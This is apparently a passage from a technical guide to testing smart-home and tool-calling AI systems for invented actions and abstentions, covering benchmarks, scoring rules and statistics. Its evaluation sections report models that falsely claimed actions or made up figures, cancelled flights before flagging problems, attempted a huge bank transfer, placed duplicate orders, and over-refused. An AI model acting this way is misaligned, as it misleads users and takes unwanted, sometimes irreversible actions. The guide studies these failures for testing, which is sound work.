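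The same method works on a menu of options. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) had Jev choose the answer to simple sums of the form *a* + *b* − *c* from menus that included "None". Jev chose the right answer 99% of the time when it was on the menu, but chose "None" only 7% of the time when it was missing. Jev seems to have been picking the most plausible number without establishing that any of them was right. Had every menu contained the right answer, Jev would have appeared to do the sums reliably.

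Editing a home to make a command impossible can fail if the user's request can still be met in another acceptable way. For example, if the air conditioner is removed, a fan may still satisfy "make the bedroom cooler". The tester therefore has to work out the right response separately for the original and edited homes.

### Vary the wording

HomeBench's requests nearly always name the room, the device, the operation and the value, as in "Set the brightness of the light in the kitchen to 20." People are usually less thorough. Masood and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite most of the requests in three other styles, and they call the result Trek-Base:

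- *explicit*, which is colloquial but complete: "Can you set the kitchen light to 20?"
- *implied device*: "Make the kitchen pretty dim, around 20."
- *goal only*: "It is too bright in the kitchen."

The table shows the percentage of requests that four systems got exactly right. VCU-LLM is another small home-control model, which Masood and colleagues rebuilt from its paper.

| System | Original | Explicit | Implied device | Goal only | All |
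|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | 99.8 | 91.3 | 86.5 | 77.1 | 89.7 |
| Trail | 99.4 | 88.5 | 81.7 | 70.3 | 86.2 |
| VCU-LLM | 95.9 | 84.3 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 84.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, prompted only | 78.8 | 42.4 | 44.2 | 19.6 | 49.5 |

A test with only the original wording would have made the top two systems look almost perfect. The prompted model lost 36 points just because the phrasing sounded more like speech.

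Some of the errors in the goal-only column could be sensible actions. Masood and colleagues reworded the commands but kept the original answer key. Their example, "It is too bright in the kitchen", was originally "Turn off the light in the kitchen", so a system that dims the light or closes the blinds fails. Removing the name of the device can also make an unsupported request supported. "Turn on the living-room fan" is impossible without a fan, but "it's stuffy in the living room" may be a good reason to start the air conditioner. A tester who writes goal-only requests should list every acceptable action, and should always name the device when testing how the system handles a missing one.

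GPT-5's instructions also required it to keep every number when rewording a command, because a request for 150% brightness is no longer out of range if it becomes "make it really bright".

### Fix the answer key

The tester should settle the right response to every command before any system runs. For the harder test described below, Masood and colleagues wrote down an order of checks, which is worth copying:

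1. If the room or the device doesn't exist, refuse.
2. If the wording fits two devices, refuse.
3. If the home doesn't say what the device can do, or the operation isn't listed, refuse.
4. For a relative change such as "20% dimmer", start from the current value.
5. If the result is outside the allowed range, refuse, and never substitute the nearest allowed value.

A product that can ask questions would ask one instead of giving the second refusal. Masood and colleagues also recorded the reason for each refusal, such as "unknown device" or "ambiguous target", which makes it possible to report results by category.

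At least two people should label the commands independently. Arora and colleagues' annotators agreed on only 73% to 80% of messages, mainly because the intent definitions were unclear and overlapped. Disagreement on that scale means the labeling rules need more work.

Checking only a small sample of requests can leave errors in the answer key. Li and colleagues reviewed 10% of the generated requests in each home. Masood and colleagues later dropped 1,310 of the 15,476 test requests (8.5%) in their adapted version because the answers were inconsistent. Some answers, for example, named an undefined action or used a value outside the allowed range. The top two systems in the table above are only 3.5 points apart, so keeping the faulty requests might have changed their order.

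An answer key can also reject a correct command because of its formatting. HomeBench requires the text `set_mode(fan_only)`, so GPT-4o failed when it put quotation marks around `fan_only`. Li and colleagues attributed 34% of the model's mistakes to such format errors. Comparing parsed actions instead of text avoids this problem.

Evaluators sometimes notice a mistake in the answer key only when a system gives a better answer. Correcting it is reasonable, but someone who has seen the outputs may check most carefully the cases where their preferred system was marked wrong. Kasnesis and colleagues revised three answers and one prompt in other parts of their benchmark after seeing outputs. They reported that the changes raised the hosted model's score and slightly lowered those of three local models, which went against their conclusion, and they released both versions of the key. An integrator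 should also report how corrections change the scores, release both versions, and rescore every system with the corrected key.

### Hold part of the set back

Developers adjust prompts and thresholds until a system does well on the commands they can see, so the final figures should come from commands they haven't seen. Splitting the sentences at random isn't enough, because a system that has learned the pattern from "set the kitchen light to 20" in one part can do well on "set the hall light to 30" in the other. Larson and colleagues put all of a crowd worker's supported queries in the same part, and divided the out-of-scope queries by the prompt that had produced them.

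HomeBench's training and test portions share both homes and sentence templates. To measure the effect of this overlap, Masood and colleagues built Trek-Robust, a set of about 2,000 requests in which they changed the home, its description or the way it expects commands. The fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, which had been trained on about 22,000 of the adapted HomeBench requests, fell from 89.7% on Trek-Base to 69.8% on Trek-Robust. Trail, which had also been trained on HomeBench data, fell from 86.2% to 85.3%.

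| What changed | Trail | Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Needed information hidden or unknown (refusal is right) | 88.5 | 24.5 |
| Answer depends on the device's current state | 99.5 | 47.0 |
| Commands use another system's format | 91.5 | 60.0 |
| Paired homes | 85.1 | 79.9 |
| Unfamiliar capability | 67.0 | 62.0 |
| New home | 68.5 | 67.0 |
| New names for rooms and devices | 92.0 | 91.5 |
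| Same home, described in a different layout | 85.5 | 91.0 |
| Much larger home | 90.5 | 95.0 |

The first three rows account for nearly all of the difference. Without them, and with the rest weighted by size, Trail would score 82.0% and the fine-tuned model 80.9%. Trail was likely to do well on the second and third rows because it does the arithmetic for the second in ordinary code and picks from whatever commands the home lists.

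The first row matters most for measuring invented actions, because any action is wrong in those cases. The fine-tuned model mostly failed to refuse. Its prompt had an instruction to refuse when a device or attribute didn't exist, but none about capabilities marked "unknown", so the missing instruction may explain some of the 64-point gap. The failure is still realistic, because real device lists have gaps.

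The results in the new-home row are a concern for both systems. Masood and colleagues also retrained Trail without any requests from 20 of the 100 homes, and it scored 86.0% on those 20, about the same as before. It scored 68.5% on the entirely new homes, which have unfamiliar device types and often several devices of the same type in one room. Testing only on held-out homes that resemble the training homes would not have revealed this problem.

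Machine-written requests limit what all of these results can show. GPT-3.5 wrote HomeBench's sentences and GPT-5 reworded them. GPT-5 also wrote the requests and answers for six of Trek-Robust's nine categories. Both leading systems were trained on sentences from the same source as the test, so the results don't show how well either handles the slang, spelling mistakes and half-finished thoughts in Arora and colleagues' logs.

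### Dividing up 600 commands

An integrator with time to write and check 600 typed commands for a smart home could divide them like this. (Noise and accents need separate recordings.)

| Category | Commands | Of which in minimal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Supported and fully specified | 240 | 100 |
| Absent device | 70 | 40 |
| Near-miss name | 60 | 0 |
| Absent capability | 50 | 30 |
| Ambiguous target | 40 | 20 |
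| Value out of range | 30 | 10 |
| Missing detail | 30 | 0 |
| Ordinary talk | 30 | 0 |
| Partly supported | 30 | 0 |
| Unrelated topic | 20 | 0 |

The sample has 240 supported requests and 230 unsupported ones because the over-abstention rate and the invented-action rate each need a reasonable number of cases. These proportions aren't meant to match real use, but the integrator can later weight the results by the mix found in the logs.

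Requests that name absent devices or use near-miss names are the largest groups of unsupported requests because a system may act on a similar device instead of rejecting them. Requests on unrelated topics are easier to reject, so they are the smallest group, with twenty commands. That is enough to reveal a system that acts on everything, though each error changes the category's error rate by five percentage points.

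One half of each of the 100 pairs belongs in the supported row. For example, "Turn off the light" is fully specified in a room with one lamp but ambiguous in a room with two. The other 140 supported requests should come from real logs where possible, supplemented so that every lock, oven and other risky device appears several times.

A partly supported request combines something possible with something impossible, such as "turn off the hall light and the fan" in a home with no fan. The system should carry out the possible part, so the tester should exclude these 30 requests from the invented-action rate and score each part separately.

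Half of every category goes into the held-back set. Both members of a pair must go in the same set, as must all rewordings of the same request. The held-back set should also include some device types and phrasings that appear nowhere in the other half, because unfamiliar devices were among the hardest cases for both systems in Trek-Robust.

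## Scoring responses and computing error rates

Each test command produces a log of what the system executed and a reply to the user. Scorers check the log first because the reply doesn't always match it. A system can reply that it was unable to do something it has just done, or report success when it has done nothing.

### Read the log, then the reply

The log should list every call that would change something, with its arguments and result, including calls that failed. Checking the state of the home afterward is easier, but it misses actions that the system later reversed, such as unlocking the front door in the earlier example, and attempts that failed only by luck. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked language models in a simulation to transfer $5,000,000 from a personal bank account, expecting a careful model to question the amount. Three models tried to send the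 money. The transfer failed only because the account held $4,825.33, so the balance afterward was the same as if the models had refused.

A model's reply may report an action it never took, or point out a problem only after it has acted. In one task, the instructions told the model to check that relief supplies were available before requesting them, but the tool for checking was missing. Gemini 3 Flash called no tools, yet reported made-up stock figures and the number of a submission that didn't exist. In another task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before they pointed this out.

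A tester can score each response in this order:

1. Find every state-changing call in the log. Looking up a device's state doesn't count.
2. Compare those calls, including their arguments, with the answer key. Any missing or extra action is an error.
3. Compare the reply with the log.

In their live trial, Kasnesis and colleagues had a rater apply much the same rule, checking whether the requested effect happened, whether anything else changed, and whether the reply claimed anything untrue. The error rates below come from the first two checks. A bad reply can make a response fail even when the log shows the correct actions, but an unwanted action can't count as an abstention, however good the reply is.

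### Crossing the two checks

Liu and colleagues applied both checks to 17 language models. Their benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In each pair, one task is possible and the other contains a single change that makes it a mistake to go ahead. The change might be a missing detail, a removed tool or a record that contradicts the request.

A program searches the log for the actions the possible version calls for. Separately, a judge model, GPT-5.4, reads only the reply and decides whether it refuses, asks a question or flags the problem. When a task calls for an action, the tested model has to pass both checks. About half of the tasks ask only for a report, so they are scored on the reply alone.

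The two checks give four outcomes for the tasks where the model should hold back:

| Log | Reply | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| No forbidden action | Refuses, asks or flags the problem | 59.9% |
| No forbidden action | Does none of these | 17.8% |
| Forbidden action | Does none of these | 19.7% |
| Forbidden action | Refuses, asks or flags the problem | 2.6% |

The last row covers cases like the flight cancellation, where the model acts and then refuses. Liu and colleagues consider this the most dangerous outcome because it falsely reassures the user about an action that may be irreversible. It was rare overall, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did it in 10.1% and 8.6% of the runs that called for an action. Scoring only the replies would have counted those runs as good refusals.

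The second row counts as a failure because a silent stop gives the user no information. Counting silence as success would raise some models' scores a great deal, with Kimi K2.5 rising from 33.5% to 57.6% of pairs. In a command interface, silence is not an invented action, but it should still be counted separately. So should a false report of success when no action was taken, which would fall in the same row.

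The log check compares tool names and ignores arguments, so it would accept a transfer to the wrong account as the right action. It also looks only for the actions that the possible version of the task calls for, so it could miss a substitution that used another tool. The check is good enough for studying whether a model decides to act, which was the aim, but an integrator's home test should also check arguments and count any state-changing call.

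### How well the models did

On average, the models passed 80.6% of the feasible tasks and 59.1% of the tasks where they should have held back. *Paired accuracy*, the share of pairs in which a model got both tasks right, ranged from 33.0% for GPT-4o to 59.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These results look much worse than the 99.1% that Claude Sonnet 5 scored on device commands, but the tests are very different. Many of these tasks take several steps, and some expect the model to ask for confirmation before an action that the user clearly requested. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96.7% of pairs right when a tool was missing, the closest match to an absent device, but no model got more than 40.0% right when sources contradicted each other.

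The order of log entries helps explain the failures. Some problems became apparent only when a tool returned a result. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the model had already received evidence of the problem and went ahead anyway.

A different prompt can also raise scores above 59.5%, even for these models, the newest of which were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Liu and colleagues added a paragraph telling the model to check that each request was clear, consistent and achievable, and to refuse or ask if it wasn't. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 40.1% to 62.9%. They wrote the paragraph knowing what the benchmark tests, so this result probably overstates the method's benefit, but a single permissive sentence also raised the score to 55.6%. With the full paragraph, however, Opus 4.7 abstained on 40.7% of the possible tasks, up from 18.8%, and its paired accuracy fell from 59.1%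 to 51.2%.

The software that connects the model to its tools mattered too. Kimi K2.5 went from 33.5% to 45.4% when different software ran it. Integrators should therefore test the assembled product with its real prompt rather than rely on a score for the model alone.

### How strict to be about refusals

The refusal rule in *OmniSmartHome*, described earlier, sets a higher bar for the reply. Besides a clear refusal, the right reason and no false claim of a change, it requires every fact in the reply to agree with the log. Each impossible request has one of four labelled reasons:

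- the device doesn't exist;
- nothing in the room can make the requested change;
- the device is already at its limit;
- the timing is contradictory, as in "in 25 minutes, at 11:43" when those are different moments.

Marking a refusal as incorrect when its reason is wrong or missing is strict but sensible, because the reason affects what the user does next. A user told that the fan is already at full speed will stop asking, while one told that the fan isn't responding may check the plug.

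The two benchmarks would score some replies differently. Suppose someone asks for the bedside lamp in a room that has only a ceiling light, and the assistant answers, "Did you mean the ceiling light?" Liu and colleagues would count the question as an abstention. It fails under *OmniSmartHome*'s rule because the assistant doesn't say that the request is impossible. Most users would probably be happy with the question. The invented-action rate is the same under both rules because it depends only on the log. A tester can therefore calculate it first and report the quality of the refusals separately.

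Judging replies also adds error. GPT-5.4 disagreed with the majority of three human annotators on 4 of 200 replies, each time labeling a reply a refusal when the majority did not. Changing the judge had a larger effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro's paired accuracy was 59.4% with GPT-5.4 as the judge, 55.1% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 64.2% with GLM-5, an open model. People should check a sample of any judge's verdicts.

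### Six measures

The table below applies six measures to the invented test from earlier, which has 80 supported and 20 unsupported requests. For the last measure, suppose that each unsupported request has a supported twin, and that the system got both right in 9 of the 20 pairs.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-action rate | correct actions ÷ supported requests | 70/80 = 87.5% |
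| Wrong-action rate | wrong actions ÷ supported requests | 4/80 = 5.0% |
| Over-abstention rate | abstentions ÷ supported requests | 6/80 = 7.5% |
| Invented-action rate | unsupported requests acted on ÷ unsupported requests | 10/20 = 50.0% |
| Precision of executed actions | correct actions ÷ all executed actions | 70/84 = 83.3% |
| Paired accuracy | pairs with both right ÷ pairs | 9/20 = 45.0% |

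The first three rates add up to 100% if every supported request has exactly one of those outcomes. A response that includes both the right action and an unrequested one therefore counts as a wrong action. An incomplete response, such as switching off one of two lamps, needs its own category. When requests call for several actions, precision should count each action separately.

Timeouts and crashes also need a scoring rule. Liu and colleagues exclude 83 runs that ended without a usable response, and in 77 of them the model had used up its allowed turns. Counting all 83 as failures lowered GPT-4o's paired accuracy from 33.3% to 30.5%. The user's light stays off whether the system refuses or times out, so a command test should count a timeout on a supported request as an abstention, after checking that the log contains no action.

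### Which measures a useless system can game

The next table scores the always-acting and never-acting systems from earlier on the same test.

| Measure | Always acts | Never acts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-action rate | 100% (ideal) | 0% |
| Wrong-action rate | 0% (ideal) | 0% (ideal) |
| Over-abstention rate | 0% (ideal) | 100% |
| Invented-action rate | 100% | 0% (ideal) |
| Precision of executed actions | 80% | undefined |
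| Paired accuracy | 0% | 0% |

Each of the first four measures gives a perfect score to at least one of these systems. Precision can also mislead, because a system that acted correctly on the easiest command in the test and refused everything else would have a precision of 100%.

Paired accuracy is the only one of the six measures on which neither system can get a misleadingly good score. A system that guesses, acting with probability *p* whatever the request, gets both halves of a pair right with probability at most *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 25%.

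Like the other single scores, though, paired accuracy can hide large differences between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were nearly tied, at 59.5% and 59.4%. But Gemini passed 90.5% of the possible tasks and 65.4% of the impossible ones, while Opus passed 76.5% and 79.0%. An integrator might prefer Opus for a lock and Gemini for a music player.

It is also useful to know whether a change has made a system better at telling supported requests from unsupported ones, or only more reluctant to act. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let *H* be the share of unsupported requests on which the system abstains, and *F* the share of supported ones. Let *z* convert each share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Then:

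- discrimination: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- leaning toward action: *c* = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

In the invented test, *H* is 50% and *F* is 7.5%, so *d′* is 1.44 and *c* is 0.72. A positive *c* means the system leans toward acting.

When Liu and colleagues gave Opus 4.7 the cautious prompt, its *d′* rose only from 1.73 to 1.77, while *c* fell from 0.01 to −0.65. The prompt made the model more reluctant but hardly more discerning. Gemini 3 Flash improved on both measures, with *d′* rising from 1.49 to 1.90 and *c* falling from 0.85 to 0.24.

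### How far chance can shift a rate

A rate measured on a test sample is an estimate. The held-back half of the 600-command sample described earlier has 115 unsupported requests. If a system acts on 8 of them, its invented-action rate is 7.0%, but another 115 requests of the same kinds might have given 4% or 12%.

The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval. The textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly for rare errors. If the system makes no errors, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as though the test had proved the system perfect. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

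(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of requests and *z* is 1.96. For 8 in 115, the interval runs from 3.6% to 13.1%. An "exact" interval, computed directly from the binomial distribution, is usually a little wider. Either is fine if the tester reports the method and the counts.

If *n* independent tests produce no errors, the *rule of three* says with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after a test with no errors.

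Claude Sonnet 5 acted on none of the 39 impossible requests in the offline test by Kasnesis and colleagues. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 7.7% on the false positive rate for such requests, and the exact calculation gives 7.4%. A two-sided 95% interval reaches about 9%. The result is therefore compatible with a system that acts on about one impossible request in 14. To lower the one-sided limit to 1%, a system would have to act on none of 299 impossible requests.

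Confidence intervals account only for sampling error, not for kinds of request that the test left out. Sonnet 5's live failure with the missing door sensor involved a rule meant to run later, whereas the offline device-control cases were immediate commands. Testing more immediate commands would have narrowed the interval without revealing this failure.

### Comparing two systems

When two systems answer the same commands, the tester can compare them with McNemar's test, which uses only the commands where one system was right and the other wrong. If the systems are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that was right on any of those commands. The test gives the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

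Kasnesis and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 5 with Gemma4 26B, the best all-round local model in their study. The two differed on only five of the 116 device-control cases, and Sonnet was right on all five. If each model were equally likely to be the correct one when they differed, the same model would be right all five times with probability 2 × (½)⁵, or 6.25%, which just misses the conventional 5% cut-off. Six out of six would have given 3.1%. The test had too few cases to show a difference, so the result doesn't establish that the two models are equally good at this job. Finding out would require new commands rather than another run of the same 116 cases.

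The result for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 is much better evidence of a tie. On the 251 pairs for which both models gave usable responses, Gemini alone was right on 35 and Opus alone on 36. They were about equally accurate overall but succeeded on some different tasks.

It is best to run McNemar's test separately on supported and unsupported requests. Otherwise, one system's extra refusals can cancel out the other's extra invented actions.

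### Repeated runs and shared templates

A system can respond differently to the same command on different days. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on the whole benchmark three times. Its paired accuracy barely changed, at 52.6%, 53.5% and 55.1%, but its result flipped at least once on 16.2% of the tasks where it should have held back. Kimi K2.5's result flipped on 37.3% of those tasks, even at temperature 0, which should make a model's output most repeatable.

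A user may repeat a command every day, so a tester should run each unsupported command several times and report both the average invented-action rate and the share of commands that led to an action at least once. On tasks where GPT-5.5 should have held back, it failed in about 35% of runs, but 44% of the tasks had at least one failure in three runs.

Running 115 commands three times, however, gives less information than running 345 different commands, because a system that fails once on "turn on the bedside lamp" will probably fail on it again. Rewordings of one template raise the same problem. Suppose the 115 commands are 23 requests, each phrased in five ways, and the system always treats the five phrasings alike. The test then contains only 23 independent results. If the system makes no errors, the upper limit on the invented-action rate is 12.2%, compared with 2.6% for 115 independent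 commands.

Most real cases fall between these extremes, and a bootstrap can handle them. The tester draws 23 templates at random, allowing repeats, takes all the wordings and runs that belong to each, and calculates the rate. After the tester repeats this 10,000 times, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval that allows for the overlap. The bootstrap doesn't work if the system made no errors, because every draw then gives zero. In that case the rule of three, with the number of templates as *n*, is a safe choice.

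### From test rates to everyday use

The sample deliberately contains far more unsupported requests than most homes produce, so its overall precision says little about daily life. To predict precision in use, the tester combines the separate rates with the share of real requests that are unsupported, *u*. With a correct-action rate *r*, a wrong-action rate *w* and an invented-action rate *i*:

precision in use = (1 − *u*)*r* ÷ ((1 − *u*)(*r* + *w*) + *ui*)

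A system might act correctly on 90% of supported requests, act wrongly on another 4% and act on half of unsupported ones. If 10% of requests are unsupported, its precision is 0.81 ÷ 0.896, or 90.4%. If 30% are unsupported, precision falls to 78.0%. It would be 69.1% at the mattress shop whose logs Arora and colleagues studied, where the chatbot didn't support 42% of messages.

The invented-action rate may also need adjusting, because it depends on the mix of unsupported requests. Suppose a system acts on 10% of requests that are close to something it supports and on none of the unrelated ones. The held-back half has 105 close requests and 10 unrelated ones, so the rate in the test is about 9%. If the logs show that half of real unsupported requests are unrelated, the expected rate in use is 5%. But the test included only ten unrelated requests, and acting on none of them is compatible with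 a true rate of up to 26% for such requests. The tester should write more unrelated commands before relying on the 5% figure.

Percentages are hard to picture, so it helps to turn them into events per week:

- invented actions per week = 7 × requests per day × *u* × *i*
- wrong actions per week = 7 × requests per day × (1 − *u*) × *w*

A household that makes 30 requests a day, 10% of them unsupported, makes 21 unsupported requests a week. At an invented-action rate of 7%, it would see about 1.5 invented actions a week. If the 7% came from 8 errors in 115 tests, the interval of 3.6% to 13.1% means 0.7 to 2.8 a week. Sonnet 5 invented no actions in 39 requests, but its upper limit of 7.4% doesn't rule out 1.5 a week either. To show with 95% confidence that this household would see less than one invented action in 30 days, a system would need to handle about 270 unsupported requests without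 inventing an action.

Wrong actions on supported requests can easily outnumber invented actions. The same household makes nine supported requests for every unsupported one, so a wrong-action rate of 4% would produce about 7.6 wrong actions a week. Reducing that rate to 3% would prevent more unwanted actions than eliminating invented actions.

These weekly figures are averages, and few households will match them because people repeat the same requests. A family that asks for the same missing device every night may see seven invented actions a week, while another may see none.

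## Finding which component causes the invented actions

A high invented-action rate may come from the language model, the list of functions it receives, the wording of the prompt, or the software that restricts what it can write, and the rate alone doesn't identify which. Replacing the model is usually the most expensive fix, so it makes sense to check the others first.

Evaluators can find the cause of invented actions by changing one component, keeping everything else the same, and rerunning the same commands. The commands should come from the development half of the sample, so that the held-back half stays unseen. Each rerun should include both supported and unsupported requests, because some fixes lower the invented-action rate mainly by making the system act less often.

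### Start with the stage that failed

A product may call a language model several times for one request. Wactorz, the home system that Kasnesis and colleagues studied, uses five kinds of call to route the request, classify requests about managing the home system, pick devices and operations, plan automations, and write code for those automations. If you save the output of each call, you can see where a request first went wrong. For example, when Claude Sonnet 5 mistook "in two minutes turn off the livingroom lights" for conversation, the error was in routing, so a better device list wouldn't have helped.

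Swapping the model at only some stages can also narrow down the cause. The live trial ran the same requests with Sonnet 5 at every stage, with Sonnet 5 only for planning and code, and with local models throughout. Only the first setup switched on every light when the user asked for a rule based on a door sensor that the home didn't have. The other two replied that there was no sensor. Since the second setup also used Sonnet 5 for planning and code, the fault probably lay in one of the three earlier stages. But each setup handled the request only once, and model outputs vary, so a tester should repeat the request before blaming a stage.

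### How constrained decoding works

*Constrained decoding* lets a language model write only outputs on an approved list, such as the names of installed devices. A model writes one token at a time, and the method steps in at each one:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability.
2. The software works out which tokens could continue at least one approved output.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 100%.
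4. It picks one of the remaining tokens, then repeats the process until the output matches an approved entry.

Suppose someone says "turn on the bedroom air conditioner" in a home that has no air conditioner, and each possible answer is a single token. The probabilities below are invented.

| Possible output | No restriction | Device names and "None" allowed | Only device names allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
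| Bedroom air conditioner (doesn't exist) | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Living-room thermostat | 25% | 71% | 100% |
| "None" | 10% | 29% | 0% |
| Anything else | 5% | 0% | 0% |

If the model weren't restricted to the approved list, it would probably name the missing air conditioner, and the software that executes the call would find no such device and drop the call. The restriction makes the thermostat the most likely output, which turns a harmless error into a substitution. The system can't abstain unless the approved list includes "None" or an empty list of actions, so an integrator should check for one of these before drawing any conclusions about the model.

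Restricting a model to a correct list of device names can't stop it from substituting a listed device for the one requested. In the tests by Kasnesis and colleagues, models made 70 calls on impossible requests, and 53 of those named a device that was in the home, so a name restriction would have stopped at most 17.

The 53-to-17 split mostly reflects two weak models. Gemma4 E2B and Qwen3.5 2B together acted on 60 impossible requests, so they made at least 60 of the 70 calls. Integrators should work out the same split for their own systems. A lookup or a name restriction will stop bad calls that name missing devices, but if most bad calls name real devices, the problem is the decision to act.

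### Separating the name list from the stop rule

Constrained decoding also makes the model stop after naming a tool, when it might otherwise explain its choice or mention another tool. Comparing free output with constrained output therefore changes both which names the model can write and where its output ends.

Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, separated them by adding a third condition. The test used 200 matched pairs from MetaTool, a benchmark of tool choice. Both halves of a pair had the same user query and ten candidate tools, but the right tool was among the candidates in only one half. In the other, the right answer was "None", which the prompt told the model to give if no tool applied. Lee ran three small Qwen3 models in English and Korean, translating only the user's query, under three conditions:

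- *Free*: the model could write up to 256 tokens.
- *First line*: the model could write anything, but the software stopped it at the end of the first line.
- *Listed names*: the same stop rule applied, and the model could write only one of the ten names or "None".

The prompt was identical in all three. The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

| Model and language | A tool fits: free | First line | Listed names | No tool fits: free | First line | Listed names |
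|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 26.0 | 16.5 | 43.0 | 65.0 | 59.0 | 35.5 |
| 0.6B, Korean | 18.5 | 6.0 | 38.5 | 64.0 | 44.0 | 63.5 |
| 1.7B, English | 33.8 | 34.0 | 45.0 | 77.0 | 74.5 | 50.5 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 30.9 | 30.5 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 61.5 | 48.5 |
| 4B, English | 12.9 | 66.6 | 72.5 | 57.0 | 57.0 | 48.2 |
| 4B, Korean | 6.0 | 55.2 | 68.7 | 58.2 | 57.7 | 59.7 |

From the free condition to the listed-names condition, abstention accuracy fell clearly in four of the six rows, by up to 29.5 points, and barely changed in the other two. Tool selection improved in all six, so a tester who used only supported requests would have seen only gains.

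The 0.6B model in Korean shows why the middle condition matters. The stop rule lowered its abstention accuracy by 20.0 points, and the name list raised it by 19.5. Comparing only the first and last conditions would have shown a drop of half a point and suggested that constrained decoding had almost no effect.

For the 4B model in English, the stop rule produced most of the benefit. It raised tool selection from 12.9% to 66.6%, largely because the free answers often named several tools, which counted as wrong. Abstention accuracy stayed at 57.0%. Adding the name list raised tool selection by another 5.9 points but lowered abstention accuracy by 8.8 points. For a system that controls locks, it seems better to use the stop rule without the name list and then look up the name.

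The name list did correct some abstentions, turning 698 responses that were wrong under the first-line condition into correct ones across all models, languages and repeated runs. In 545 of these, the earlier output contained no readable answer. None was a correct decision that the scoring rule had rejected. The list mostly made garbled output readable, which is useful but doesn't mean the model got better at recognising a missing tool.

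The size of these effects may not carry over to a finished product. Lee used raw text prompts instead of the chat format these models normally receive. In a side test with the chat format, the share of unreadable outputs from the 0.6B model in English fell from 48.5% to 1.8%, so a name list would have much less to repair. All the results also come from one set of decoding software. But according to Lee, *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) found the same main trade-off, in which a name restriction improved tool selection and lowered abstention accuracy.

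Output restrictions can also make a system look cautious when it is unable to act. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a deployed system whose models stopped calling tools when the developer also required replies in a fixed JSON format. The format rules prevented the models from generating the tokens that begin a tool call. Such a system would have an invented-action rate of 0% and an over-abstention rate of 100%. Turning off the format requirement and repeating a few plain supported commands would reveal the cause.

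### Change the list of functions

The functions available to a model affect how often it acts when it shouldn't. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote queries that each required one of 296 tools, then withheld that tool. The model had either no tools or one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a weather question. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-8B used or made up a tool in 4.1% of cases with no tools and 36.2% with an irrelevant one. The corresponding figures for Qwen3-32B were 5.1% and 46.6%. An integrator can test for this by removing functions the product doesn't need and rerunning the unsupported requests.

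Function names can also cause invented actions. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* found that small models often write a plausible name that isn't on the list because they learned a different naming convention in training. Generating several candidate names for each function and choosing the one most familiar to the model cut these errors by 80% without retraining. If renaming functions removes most calls to nonexistent ones, the model probably understood the request but got the name wrong. Renaming is unlikely to help when the model calls a thermostat in place of an air conditioner, since it already has the thermostat's name right.

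### Missing functions and missing details

In *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on two sets of 200 conversations from the Berkeley leaderboard. In one set, the user leaves out a required detail, so the model should ask for it. In the other, a function is missing for one turn, so the model should say it can't do the task. The table shows the share of conversations in which the model gave the right kind of response at any point.

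| Model | Asked about a missing detail | Refused when a function was missing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.0% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | 40.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0% | 65.5% |
| xLAM-2-8b | 19.5% | 10.0% |
| Hammer-2.1-7B | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Zhao and colleagues tested 26 models, and 22 of them asked about missing details more often than they refused requests that needed a missing function. They suggest that this is because asking is a normal part of conversation, while refusing goes against training that rewards making function calls. An integrator who tests only vague requests such as "set an alarm" could therefore overestimate how well a model handles missing functions.

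A model can fail to refuse a request without inventing an action. In one case, Qwen3-8B had no function for filling a car's tank. When the user asked it to fill up and start the engine, it started the engine without mentioning the fuel. That is a bad reply, but the only action it took was one the user wanted.

xLAM-2-8b, a model trained specifically for tool calling, did something worse. A user asked it to buy shares while the function for placing orders was missing. It looked up the account and the share price, then called the missing function anyway, with every argument correct. When the function came back on the next turn, it called it again and placed a duplicate order. Lists of valid functions in a prompt clearly don't always stop a model from calling others, so the executing software has to check every call.

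How often this happens is less clear. Zhao and colleagues report that xLAM-2-8b called the missing function in 92.3% of 78 audited failures. But their appendix gives 78 as the total for all models in the missing-function audit, including 11 cases from gpt-oss. It also labels these calls "late", which might include calls made after the function was restored. A separate automatic check flagged a suspect call in only 43% of xLAM-2-8b's missing-function conversations. The audit is good evidence that the behaviour occurs repeatedly, but it doesn't establish 92.3% as this model's rate.

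The leaderboard's score leaves out much of this because its grader skips the turn where the model should not have acted. xLAM-2-70b had the highest overall accuracy of the open models, at 77.5%, but asked about the missing detail in only 8.5% of conversations.

### Change the prompt

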